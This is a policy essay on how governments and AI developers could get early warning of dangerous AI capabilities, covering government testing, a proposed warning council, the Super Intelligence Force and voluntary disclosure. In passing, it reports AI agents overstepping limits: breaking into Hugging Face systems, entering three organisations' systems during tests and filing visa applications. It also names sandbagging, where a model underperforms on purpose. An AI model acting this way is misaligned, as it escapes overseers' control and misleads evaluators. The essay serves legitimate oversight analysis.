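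Together, the two results give officials a strategic warning. In September 2025 the Chinese models were behind in hacking, so they added little to the danger. If a later one caught up, its safeguards would hardly slow an attacker, and nobody could withdraw the copies already in circulation. Officials can therefore use tests of American models to anticipate what open-weight models will do later. The lead time is how long open-weight models take to catch up, which officials can estimate only by repeating the tests on each new release.

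This monitoring has limits. Testers can examine a foreign model only once it is public, so they cannot warn of its dangers before release. If the developer keeps the weights to itself, testers have to use its commercial service, where the developer can see what they ask. CAISI's evaluation also compared prices and counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. Those measurements may interest buyers and diplomats, but they have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Foreign readers may also suspect that a department which promotes American industry chose them to discredit a competitor.

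Outsiders have had less information for judging models since June 2026, when administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the new order into effect, the Hindustan Times reports. The centre continued to test models internally. Banks and hospitals choosing among open-weight models lost a free source of safety information, as did foreign governments. Small open-source developers have also had less chance to be heard than large companies, because the White House largely left them out of its preview of the framework, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

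### What testing before release misses

If governments test models only before release, they never test the ones that developers keep for their own use. The 30 days in Trump's order end with release to trusted partners, so a company that uses a model only for its own research may never start the process. Such a model can still do harm. In 2026, Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's own security tests.

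Defenders of government testing answer that it doesn't have to happen around the release date. The order already allows a developer to submit a model that is still under development, and an agreement could provide for tests at set points during training. UK AISI has begun to work on this. In October 2026 it published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

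The version testers examine may also differ from the one the public gets. Developers often keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, and afterwards they give it new tools that can make it more capable. The 2024 agreements allowed for this by also providing access after release, but a small team that retests old models has less time for new ones.

Even a test of the right version may reveal little about how the model behaves outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that tests become less reliable when they involve many agents working together rather than a single model.

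These criticisms weaken a reassuring result more than an alarming one. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a water system has the skill to do so, but one that fails may only have lacked the right tools or enough time. An official should therefore give much more weight to a government warning than to a government all-clear. Some doubt remains even about successes, since UK AISI's simulated corporate network had no defenders.

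Developers may also refuse to take part, because officials who see a dangerous result may want to delay the model. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that this prospect could change how companies plan their releases. In June 2026 the administration had already made Anthropic take two models offline for some weeks, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Supporters can reply that testing also helps developers, because government testers may find a weakness before an attacker does. OpenAI has urged officials to preserve CAISI's role and give it more money. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment, no matter who ran it.

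### Budget and independence

Most of the leading developers are in the United States, but the US centre that tests their models, now called CAISSI, has only about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. It has also lost staff and changed leaders repeatedly. The White House removed one director within days of his appointment in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since then.

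A tester's budget limits what it can find. Long agent tasks use a lot of computing power, and staff must build each test and read through what the model did. A centre with few staff may have to choose between examining one model thoroughly and five quickly. Supporters reply that such a centre could concentrate on tests that require classified knowledge and check a sample of the companies' own results, rather than repeat everything the developers do. That would make a small budget go further, but CAISSI would then depend partly on the company reports that government testing was supposed to make less necessary.

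The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of its science office. An official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

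Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the AI industry, which the president has largely trusted to police itself. Neither news report gives an example of an altered finding. But such changes are harder to detect now that publication has halted, because outsiders can no longer compare the centre's results with the companies' own. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

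Others think the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A warning may also more quickly reach someone with the power to act if it goes straight to a White House office instead of through the Commerce Department. But the same office then decides who else hears it. If the official in the water example doubts the finding or finds it inconvenient, the utilities may never learn of it, and nobody outside will know to ask.

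UK AISI is part of a government department, so it is not independent of ministers either. But it has continued to publish, including its results on Mythos Preview, which other governments and researchers can check against their own. A testing body inside government can therefore let outsiders judge its work, as long as ministers allow it to publish.

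## The case for an intelligence-style warning council

Developers' reports and government tests usually describe one model at a time. Supporters of a warning council argue that some dangers become visible only when someone combines findings from several sources. In July 2026 Hugging Face knew that someone was breaking into its systems, but OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications during testing, according to a New York Times report relayed by MeriTalk (2026). An officer who saw only one of them would have had little reason to suspect an AI company's test.

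In the water example, the developer's testers know by 30 March that their model can break into the utilities' control software. Suppose a second company has just closed the account of a user who kept asking for plans of pumping stations, and an intelligence agency has heard a foreign hacking group discuss American water systems. None of these facts is very alarming by itself, because the model is unreleased, curious users are common and hackers boast. An official who knew all three would ask whether the hacking group could get the model. She might also tell the software's maker to start the repair on 6 April, without waiting for CISA's testers to finish, and the utilities would be safe a week earlier.

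In the Oman Observer, Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, uses past disasters to argue for a warning council. Before 11 September 2001, an FBI memo from Phoenix flagged suspicious students at flight schools, other reports placed two al-Qaeda operatives in the United States, and classified reports pointed to an imminent plot. Nobody pieced these signs together into a warning that made officials act. The warnings in her other examples needed less piecing together. Engineers warned that cold weather could damage the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, and analysts predicted that a tsunami could overwhelm the defences at Fukushima. People in charge had reasons to discount these warnings, so a council would have helped only if it had forced a decision.

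Easterly's examples all ended in disaster, and she does not count similar warnings that were not followed by one. Her examples show that institutions can ignore good warnings, but not how often a council's warnings would be right.

### How warning analysts work

Warning analysts begin by defining the event they fear, narrowly enough that people could later agree on whether it had happened. They then list what would have to happen first and assign someone to watch for each item, because an item nobody watches will always appear inactive. They review the list on fixed dates, even when nothing alarming has happened, because slow changes rarely prompt a review.

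When several items change, the analysts argue for the most dangerous plausible explanation. In July 1968 the Soviet Union called up reservists and took lorries away from the harvest for what it called a supply exercise. An analyst could have accepted that account or argued that an invasion was coming. Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia the next month. Nobody has to believe the dangerous explanation. One analyst argues for it, colleagues attack the argument, and together they work out what new evidence would settle the matter. They then brief a named person with the power to act, including on what they still don't know.

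Automated AI research shows how this might work for AI. The feared event is that an AI system does most of the research for a more capable successor without people directing it. Other dangerous capabilities could then arrive faster than testers can measure them. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects developers to track this possibility even if the government leaves them to choose their own safety measures, as he writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. A short indicator list might look like this:

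| What would have to happen first | What analysts could watch | Who could tell them |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents finish research tasks that take skilled people weeks | Success rates on unpublished research problems | Government testers and developers |
| A developer lets agents start experiments without approval | Changes to the company's internal permissions | The developer and its employees |
| Agents get a large share of the company's computing power | Records of which projects use the chips | The developer and data-centre owners |
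| The agents' work improves the next model | Gains that extra staff and computing power do not explain | The developer and outside evaluators |
| A foreign developer reaches the same stage | Chip purchases, hiring and a sudden stop in publications | Intelligence agencies and academics |

Suppose the analysts review this list every week. In June one developer reports that its agents now start small experiments by themselves. In July a data-centre owner mentions that the same developer has moved a fifth of its chips from serving customers to research. The developer may be preparing a large training run. A more dangerous possibility is that agents now direct much of its research, and the results are good enough to justify the lost sales.

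The analysts ask the company whether its staff or its AI agents design the experiments running on those chips. If the company shows that its staff design nearly all of them, the dangerous explanation becomes much less likely. If agents design most of them, or the company won't answer, the analysts brief the responsible official that week. They might recommend that government testers examine the agents before the company gives them more chips.

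Private companies hold much of this information, and American intelligence agencies face legal limits on spying on domestic firms. A council would therefore need the companies' cooperation. Its list could also be wrong. Cold War analysts had studied how armies prepared for earlier wars, but nobody has watched an AI system take over AI research. A breakthrough might come from one small experiment that barely changes how the company uses its chips.

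### Easterly's weekly council

Easterly proposes that the federal government convene an "AI risks council" every week, where technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would meet top intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities in proprietary and open-weight models, along with intelligence about developers in China and elsewhere. Reporting laws and government tests would not normally bring all this material together.

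The council would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signs is, and what the government should do now if it is true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most plausible scenarios, with the evidence for and against each, the main gaps in knowledge and specific steps to reduce the risk. Agencies would use the list of gaps to decide what information to collect before the next meeting. If nobody knows whether the hacking group in the water example can get the model, the council can assign that question to an agency and expect an answer a week later.

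The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for deciding what to do. This official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response and raise the gravest risks with the president. Having a single recipient makes it harder for each agency to assume that another is dealing with a warning. It also means investigators will know whom to question if, for example, the official reads that the water systems are open to attack and does nothing.

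Easterly says the council would need no new agency or law. That would make it quick to set up but would limit the official's power. The official could tell government testers to examine the water-system model, but under the June order the developer could refuse to hand it over. Easterly also doesn't explain what would happen if a company stopped attending or withheld its most important findings.

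Easterly's model is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which CISA launched in 2021. It brought together technology companies (including AI developers), operators of critical infrastructure and government officials to share sensitive threat information and plan defences. In December 2021, members exchanged information about attacks on a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in a great many programs. Easterly calls the JCDC "imperfect", but says it showed that fierce competitors would cooperate on security if the government convened them with a clear purpose. She ran the agency that created it, so her favourable judgement warrants some caution.

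The JCDC is also an easier case than an AI council, because its members could all benefit from stopping an outside attacker. An AI company on the council would have to describe dangers in its own products to competitors and to officials who might want to delay a release. Cooperation on Log4j is therefore weak evidence of how candid the company would be.

Easterly says the JCDC lacked "cadence and consequence", and she adds the weekly meeting and the accountable official to provide both. But her council consists of AI companies and government officials, and leaves out the infrastructure operators that the JCDC included. A water engineer could tell the council that half the utilities have no one who can install the repair. Without that engineer, the council might recommend a measure that utilities can't carry out.

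### The Super Intelligence Force

The nearest existing body is the Super Intelligence Force (SIF), which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is Director of National Intelligence and Trump's chief adviser on AI. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The NSA and the health department are also represented, according to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*.

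The White House had not published SIF's charter when newspapers obtained a copy in October. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* lists biosecurity, water supplies, energy, finance, transport, agriculture and emergency services among SIF's areas of work. The members may consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They may also consider automated alerts, which could presumably reach officials before a company had finished its legal review of an event.

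SIF adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It must send a report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, within 120 days. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts those days from the meeting, which would make the report due on 12 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report is to cover subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. SIF also commissioned the president's science advisers to study infrastructure, biosecurity and the control of models.

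Michael has the task closest to Easterly's proposal. He is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. SIF's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the meeting produced no new rules. Two days later Clayton called the reporting process a central priority and said SIF was considering making reports mandatory, citing Anthropic's visa applications as a reason. Kupor told CNBC that the government would not simply wait for companies to report on their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

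By 12 November Michael was reporting progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents, according to CNA. Participants at the same meeting discussed how to get critical industries to report attacks that use AI, and SIF urged regulators not to punish companies that had reasonable defences but were overwhelmed by such attacks. On 3 December members of SIF met companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord and set dates for them to introduce internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not mention a finished reporting system.

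At the December meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Even if that is right, there could still be a threat that is immediate for only a few systems, or widespread but a year away. A bank deciding whether to replace its encryption needs to know which of these the government has ruled out, and on what evidence.

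SIF shares several features with Easterly's council. An intelligence chief leads it, senior security officials take part, and it has a direct line to the president. It also meets with AI companies and has one official in charge of designing a reporting system.

SIF doesn't yet do the weekly work of assembling warnings. Its meetings on 15 October, 12 November and 3 December were three or four weeks apart. Its reported members don't include company technical leaders, and after four months its main product is one policy report. Clayton chairs SIF, but public accounts of its work don't describe him as answerable for deciding what to do about each warning. Michael's system, as Stan describes it, mainly covers things that have gone wrong, so a developer whose test model breaks into a copy of the water software may have nothing to report, because the test went as planned.

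SIF also has a wider remit than a warning body needs. Its duties include dealing with consumers and religious organisations, as the Associated Press reports, and keeping the United States ahead in AI. That breadth could help it weigh the downsides of intervening, but it also means SIF must divide its attention between an urgent warning and many other subjects.

### Rivalry and secrecy

Several agencies already do parts of the work that a council would bring together. The NSA decides which models qualify for the June order's testing scheme, the Treasury set up the clearinghouse for software flaws, and the Commerce Department houses the government's main centre for testing AI models. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, whose duties include serving as the department's main contact with SIF, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super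 Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Each has a reason to think it should lead, and a company with an urgent finding may not know whom to call.

The people involved also disagree about policy. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report, based on anonymous sources, that the administration had three camps. David Sacks favoured fewer restrictions, Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models such as Claude Mythos, and Wiles and the Treasury secretary wanted companies to show new models to the government voluntarily. Sacks is now an outside participant in SIF, Hegseth is a member, and Wiles receives its report. A warning about a particular model could easily reopen their argument.

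Supporters can reply that rivalry is a reason to have a council, because it keeps agencies from sharing information and agreeing on who is in charge. Congress created Clayton's post in 2004 partly because intelligence agencies had failed to share information before 11 September. But a chairman can call a meeting and still be unable to make a rival agency share its best information, so Easterly's accountable official would need the president's visible support, especially the first time an agency refused.

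Secrecy is a harder problem. The council could discuss intelligence about foreign hackers only in a classified assessment, but the water company that must install a fix probably has no one with a security clearance. Even developers may learn little, because the June order has the government share its classified test results with them only "as appropriate" and sets no deadline, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out.

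Intelligence agencies can partly solve this by writing a second version of a warning that leaves out sources and methods, so that people without clearances can read it. In the water example, utilities need to know which software is vulnerable, how to disconnect it from the internet and when the repair will be ready, so their version could leave out which hacking group the agency overheard. The council could draft that version at the same meeting as the classified one. Nguyen proposes that SIF and an industry body agree on notification procedures for major incidents, which would also settle in advance whom to tell.

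### Pressure on the analysts

A council inside the White House can warn the president quickly, but its analysts work close to people who may dislike their conclusions. Clayton has argued that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Townhall, 2026). He may be right about the danger of falling behind China, but an analyst who thinks an American company should delay its best model would take that view to a chairman whose task force exists partly to keep the country ahead.

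A recent case shows what analysts might fear. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the acting head of the council that writes the intelligence agencies' joint assessments. The council had recently contradicted the president's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang in the United States. Gabbard's office said she was removing politics from intelligence work, while critics said she was punishing an unwelcome finding. Either explanation would make other analysts more careful about writing anything that might displease the White House.

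Company representatives have their own interests too. They may exaggerate a danger in a rival's product and play down one in their own, or exaggerate their own because a frightening capability is also impressive. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes the argument that the government should be able to test models itself because developers have "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities." A council therefore depends on the independent testers whose budget and freedom to publish are already in doubt.

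Easterly's requirement to set out evidence for and against each scenario offers some protection, because a chairman who wants a milder conclusion has to leave the contrary evidence in or remove it in front of witnesses. The council could also let members record dissents, and it could send its assessments to the congressional intelligence committees. Neither step guarantees honest advice, but both make suppressed warnings easier to discover.

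If people meet every week to find the most dangerous plausible story, they will probably find one every week. The official may then start to ignore them, as earlier audiences learned to ignore warnings that came to nothing. To prevent this, the council should be willing to report that nothing has changed, and should check its old assessments against what later happened. Meeting weekly helps, because analysts who meet only in a crisis have no quiet weeks to compare it with.

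### The warning posts that disappeared

The United States has closed specialist warning bodies before. The Watch Committee, where Cynthia Grabo worked, ended in 1975. The intelligence agencies later had a national intelligence officer for warning, whose job was to challenge the prevailing view and alert policymakers to dangers that other analysts might underrate. They abolished that post in 2011. The argument was that every analyst should warn about their own subject, and that a China specialist knows more about China than a warning specialist does.

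That argument has some merit, since warning specialists can annoy colleagues by repeating doubts the experts have already considered. But an expert who has spent ten years explaining why something won't happen may be slow to notice that it has begun. And if warning is part of everyone's job, people can easily put it off when they have a daily report to finish.

An AI council would avoid part of the old objection, since company researchers and government testers would supply the expertise that generalist warning officers lacked. It would still be easy to close, because a year without a disaster can look like proof that nobody needed the council, even if its warnings prevented one.

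SIF is even more fragile. Its mandate lasts 120 days unless Wiles extends it or moves its work to another body. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told CNN that SIF lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. The same criticism applies to Easterly's proposal. She wants the council urgently and sees an advantage in not needing a new law, but a later president could end a council set up that way as easily as Trump ended the 2023 reporting duty.

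## The case for voluntary disclosure

Supporters of voluntary disclosure expect better warnings from companies that can choose what to report and when. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out much of this case in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It argues that near misses and other early signs belong in voluntary channels because a broad legal duty could discourage companies from sharing them. It does not oppose compulsory reports of clearly defined incidents.

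Suppose that on 20 March, ten days before the developer in the water example confirms its finding, the model breaks into the control software in a single test run and nobody knows why. An engineer who trusts her contact at CISA might phone him that afternoon. If the call started a legal process, the company's lawyers would probably want to wait for confirmation. Her call would reach CISA twelve days before the 1 April report, and if the agencies then worked at the same pace, the repair would be ready on 13 May instead of 25 May. However, a voluntary system also allows the company not to call.

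The Forum also warns that vague reporting duties lead companies to over-report to protect themselves, and that companies facing a short deadline may file before they understand what happened.

Fixed duties also become outdated quickly. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company once required itself to run a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a trained model. In October 2024 it changed this to six months because the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often instead of thoroughly. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between current models and the danger level because the science could not support a precise figure. If Congress had written those rules into law, it would have had to amend the law a year later. This is a good argument against putting test methods in a statute, but a weaker one against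 a general duty to notify, which can leave the details to an agency.

Finally, a reporting duty gives officials information they could misuse. A government could use one company's dangerous findings to hold back that company's model and favour a competitor. However, officials already have some of this power, since the administration made Anthropic take two models offline in June 2026 without a reporting law.

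### How companies share information now

Developers already tell governments a good deal through several channels, but most of it arrives late or only when the company chooses.

| Channel | What a government can learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Which capabilities a company considers dangerous and how it plans to respond | Before a model exists, until the company revises the framework |
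| System card | One model's test results and safeguards | Usually on release |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The company's view of the overall danger, including from some internal models | Every three to six months, with some updates in between |
| Exchange among companies | Nothing, unless a company passes it on | No set time |
| Private briefing | An early finding, with details too dangerous to publish | Whenever the company chooses |

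Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and nine specify when or how often the company will run its tests. METR found neither in the framework of the chip maker Nvidia, and no testing schedule in that of Elon Musk's xAI, so an official could not tell from either document when to expect a warning.

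Developers' voluntary safety frameworks have influenced lawmakers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Voluntary practice can therefore show what works before lawmakers make it compulsory.

A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. If officials first learned of the water-system break-in from the system card, that would be on 1 June, the day the model went on sale. Anthropic's risk reports can give earlier notice because they also cover certain models that the public cannot use, including any that the company lets do large-scale research entirely on their own. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that such a model is in use.

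Under an agreement signed in March 2025, the Forum's member companies share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as new jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons. A company that receives a report may use it only for listed safety purposes, such as designing better tests. These limits protect trade secrets and help the members comply with competition law.

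If the water-system developer told the other members what it had found, each could test its own models for the same skill. The Frontier Model Forum credits the first year of sharing with concrete improvements in safety and security, but does not say how many of the exchanges concerned new capabilities. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, so the utilities would not hear about the finding through the exchange unless a member also contacted an official.

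Private briefings can give the most lead time. In 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, testing unreleased models, separately found the weaknesses in cryptography that came up at SIF's December meeting. The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to publish, according to a joint statement on OpenAI's website. On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to move to newer encryption that is also designed to withstand quantum computers. At least one major defender, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, already knew. Its head wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

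The warning also led OpenAI and Anthropic to bring forward the upgrade of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. American and British officials had been aiming for the start of 2031.

This is the best recent example of voluntary disclosure, but it was an easy case because the companies' own systems needed the repair and the discovery made their models look impressive. They say they reported it "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this because the companies have withheld the exact dates of discovery.

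### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's main voluntary agreement with developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Only four companies are in both the Accord and the Forum.

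The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use, and stop it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
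- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These controls could help with the first two stages of a warning, because a company that monitors its models during training is more likely to notice a new capability and check it. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the Accord doesn't require companies to notify the government, the public or anyone else at risk. It calls on companies to identify and resolve problems "promptly" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*) but sets no deadline. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

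In the water example, the developer's controls record the break-in, its internal team confirms that the monitoring worked, and the auditor agrees. The board committee reads the report and asks staff to train the model to refuse such requests. The developer has done everything the Accord calls for, but the maker of the control software still doesn't know about the flaw.

On 3 December the signatories and members of SIF agreed on a set of deadlines, according to CNA. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for them. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the January date to review compliance, which is a softer promise than the others. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has set up what it promised,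 but they leave open when the first audit will take place and whether officials will see the results.

The government's other channels do not yet fill this gap, because testing under the June executive order is voluntary and SIF was still working on its reporting system in November.

The Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the controls into law. It also commits the companies to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Even voluntary sharing may therefore need some help from Congress. The Forum wants clearer legal protection for companies that share information.

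### Voluntary data, compulsory safety reports

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes a middle position in a report from August 2026. It was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The employees feared that AI systems would soon do most AI research themselves. The Institute thought some preparation was justified but was unsure how much automation would speed up progress. As Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, explain, its staff therefore looked for "low-regret" measures, which would be worth taking even if the danger turned out to be small. They used five criteria:

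- The measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- It should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely.
- It should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It should not create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

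The Institute wants companies to publish data on the progress of AI and the automation of research, but does not want a law to require it. The data would include how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems design, how often people review the systems' work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Analysts watching for automated research would find these figures very useful. The Institute sees such publication as a return to older habits, as when OpenAI described in detail in 2020 how it had built its language model GPT-3.

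By contrast, the Institute wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents. Companies would also have to publish the documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and whistleblowers would get legal protection. The Institute supports the relevant parts of the two bills now before the House. Because the AI Incident Reporting Act covers models that can greatly speed up AI research, the mandatory measures the Institute supports include at least one capability warning.

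This division keeps the technical measures most likely to change out of the law. But voluntary publication fits poorly with the fourth criterion because, like voluntary reporting, it gives an advantage to competitors that stay silent. On the separate worry about trade secrets, the Institute argues that the leading companies already know most of the industry-wide technical figures. It also concedes that, for most of the information it wants, companies currently disclose only a limited amount or nothing.

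Published data are useful only if someone in government can interpret them. The Institute proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its budget. The centre would have a direct line to a senior official and could place its staff inside AI companies, where they might notice a change before the company published anything about it.

### Promises that companies can change

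A company can withdraw or redefine a voluntary promise just when keeping it starts to hurt the business. The best-known example is Anthropic's safety policy, which in its original 2023 version committed the company to pause development and deployment if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

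Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its danger thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards without government help. The policy adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

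Anthropic still promises to hold back a model that could dramatically speed up AI research if it cannot make a strong case that the danger is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise for when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

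The change weakened a promise to act, so it is only indirect evidence about promises to warn. In some ways the new policy commits Anthropic to more disclosure than before, since it introduced regular risk reports. But a promise to warn would be just as easy to change. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the policy after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, and the company need not publish it until the day it takes effect. Another version followed on 2 April, less than six weeks after the February one. The February policy also sets no deadline for telling a government about a dangerous finding.

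In the water example, the developer might promise in January to brief CISA on any serious hacking capability at least two months before release. In March it learns that a competitor will launch a similar model in May. The developer's board cuts the notice period to two weeks and publishes the new policy the same day. The developer complies with that policy by telling CISA about the water systems on 18 May, which is too late for the six-week repair to be ready by June.

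Anthropic itself thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for outside bodies to govern all relevant developers. A reporting duty that covered every company would remove much of the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited as a reason for weakening its promise. But it would not resolve the ambiguity in the biology tests, and officials would still have to decide how much evidence of danger should trigger a report.

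## How indicators are chosen and alert thresholds set

Whether a warning comes in time depends on what testers measure, how often they measure it and how far below the dangerous level they set the alert threshold. Developers mostly make these choices by judgement, but they can work out the drawbacks of each choice with simple arithmetic.

### What makes a good indicator

A good indicator changes early. In the water example, successful break-ins are a rather late sign, because the model already has the skill by the time testers can count them. Testers would notice a change sooner if they recorded how many steps of the attack the model completes before it gets stuck.

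The indicator must also distinguish dangerous gains from harmless ones. A general programming score would probably rise before a model learned to break into control software, but it would also rise if the model only became better at building websites.

How often testers can repeat a measurement depends on how much time and how many people it takes. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it wanted tests that it could also run more often. A test that occupies ten biologists for three months is too slow to repeat at that pace.

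People can game an indicator to make a model look more or less capable than it is. A developer that wants to impress customers may train a model on questions like those in the test, while one that wants to stay below a threshold may give the model poor tools. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Finally, an indicator needs room to rise. If the best models already score near the top of a test, the test is saturated, and even a large gain in capability will hardly change their scores.

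None of these five candidates does well on every count:

| Indicator | Moves early? | Separates danger from harmless progress? | Cheap to repeat? | Hard to game? | Room to rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, developers know it before training | Poorly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Benchmark scores | Sometimes | Depends on the questions | Yes | No | Often not for long |
| Time horizon | Yes, while the trend holds | Fairly well, if the tasks are dangerous ones | No | Fairly | Until testers run out of long tasks |
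| Expert-judged help to novices | No | Better than the others | No | Fairly | Yes |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Yes | Partly | Yes, for the developer | No | Yes |

Training compute is the total computing power used to train a model. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) rate trends in computing power among the most robust signals of progress, but point out that a model needs more than computing power to be capable. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which AI models largely drafted under human direction, is about predicting when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

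A fixed compute threshold also becomes a less reliable guide to capability over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a model today takes 10²⁶ operations, which was the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A year later, a developer might train an equally capable model with between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and would not have to report it. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training compute.

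Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions. They are cheap, but Sarma and colleagues note that leading ones often saturate within two years, and that researchers have found test questions in training data. Testers can make a benchmark useful for longer by keeping some questions secret and writing new ones every month.

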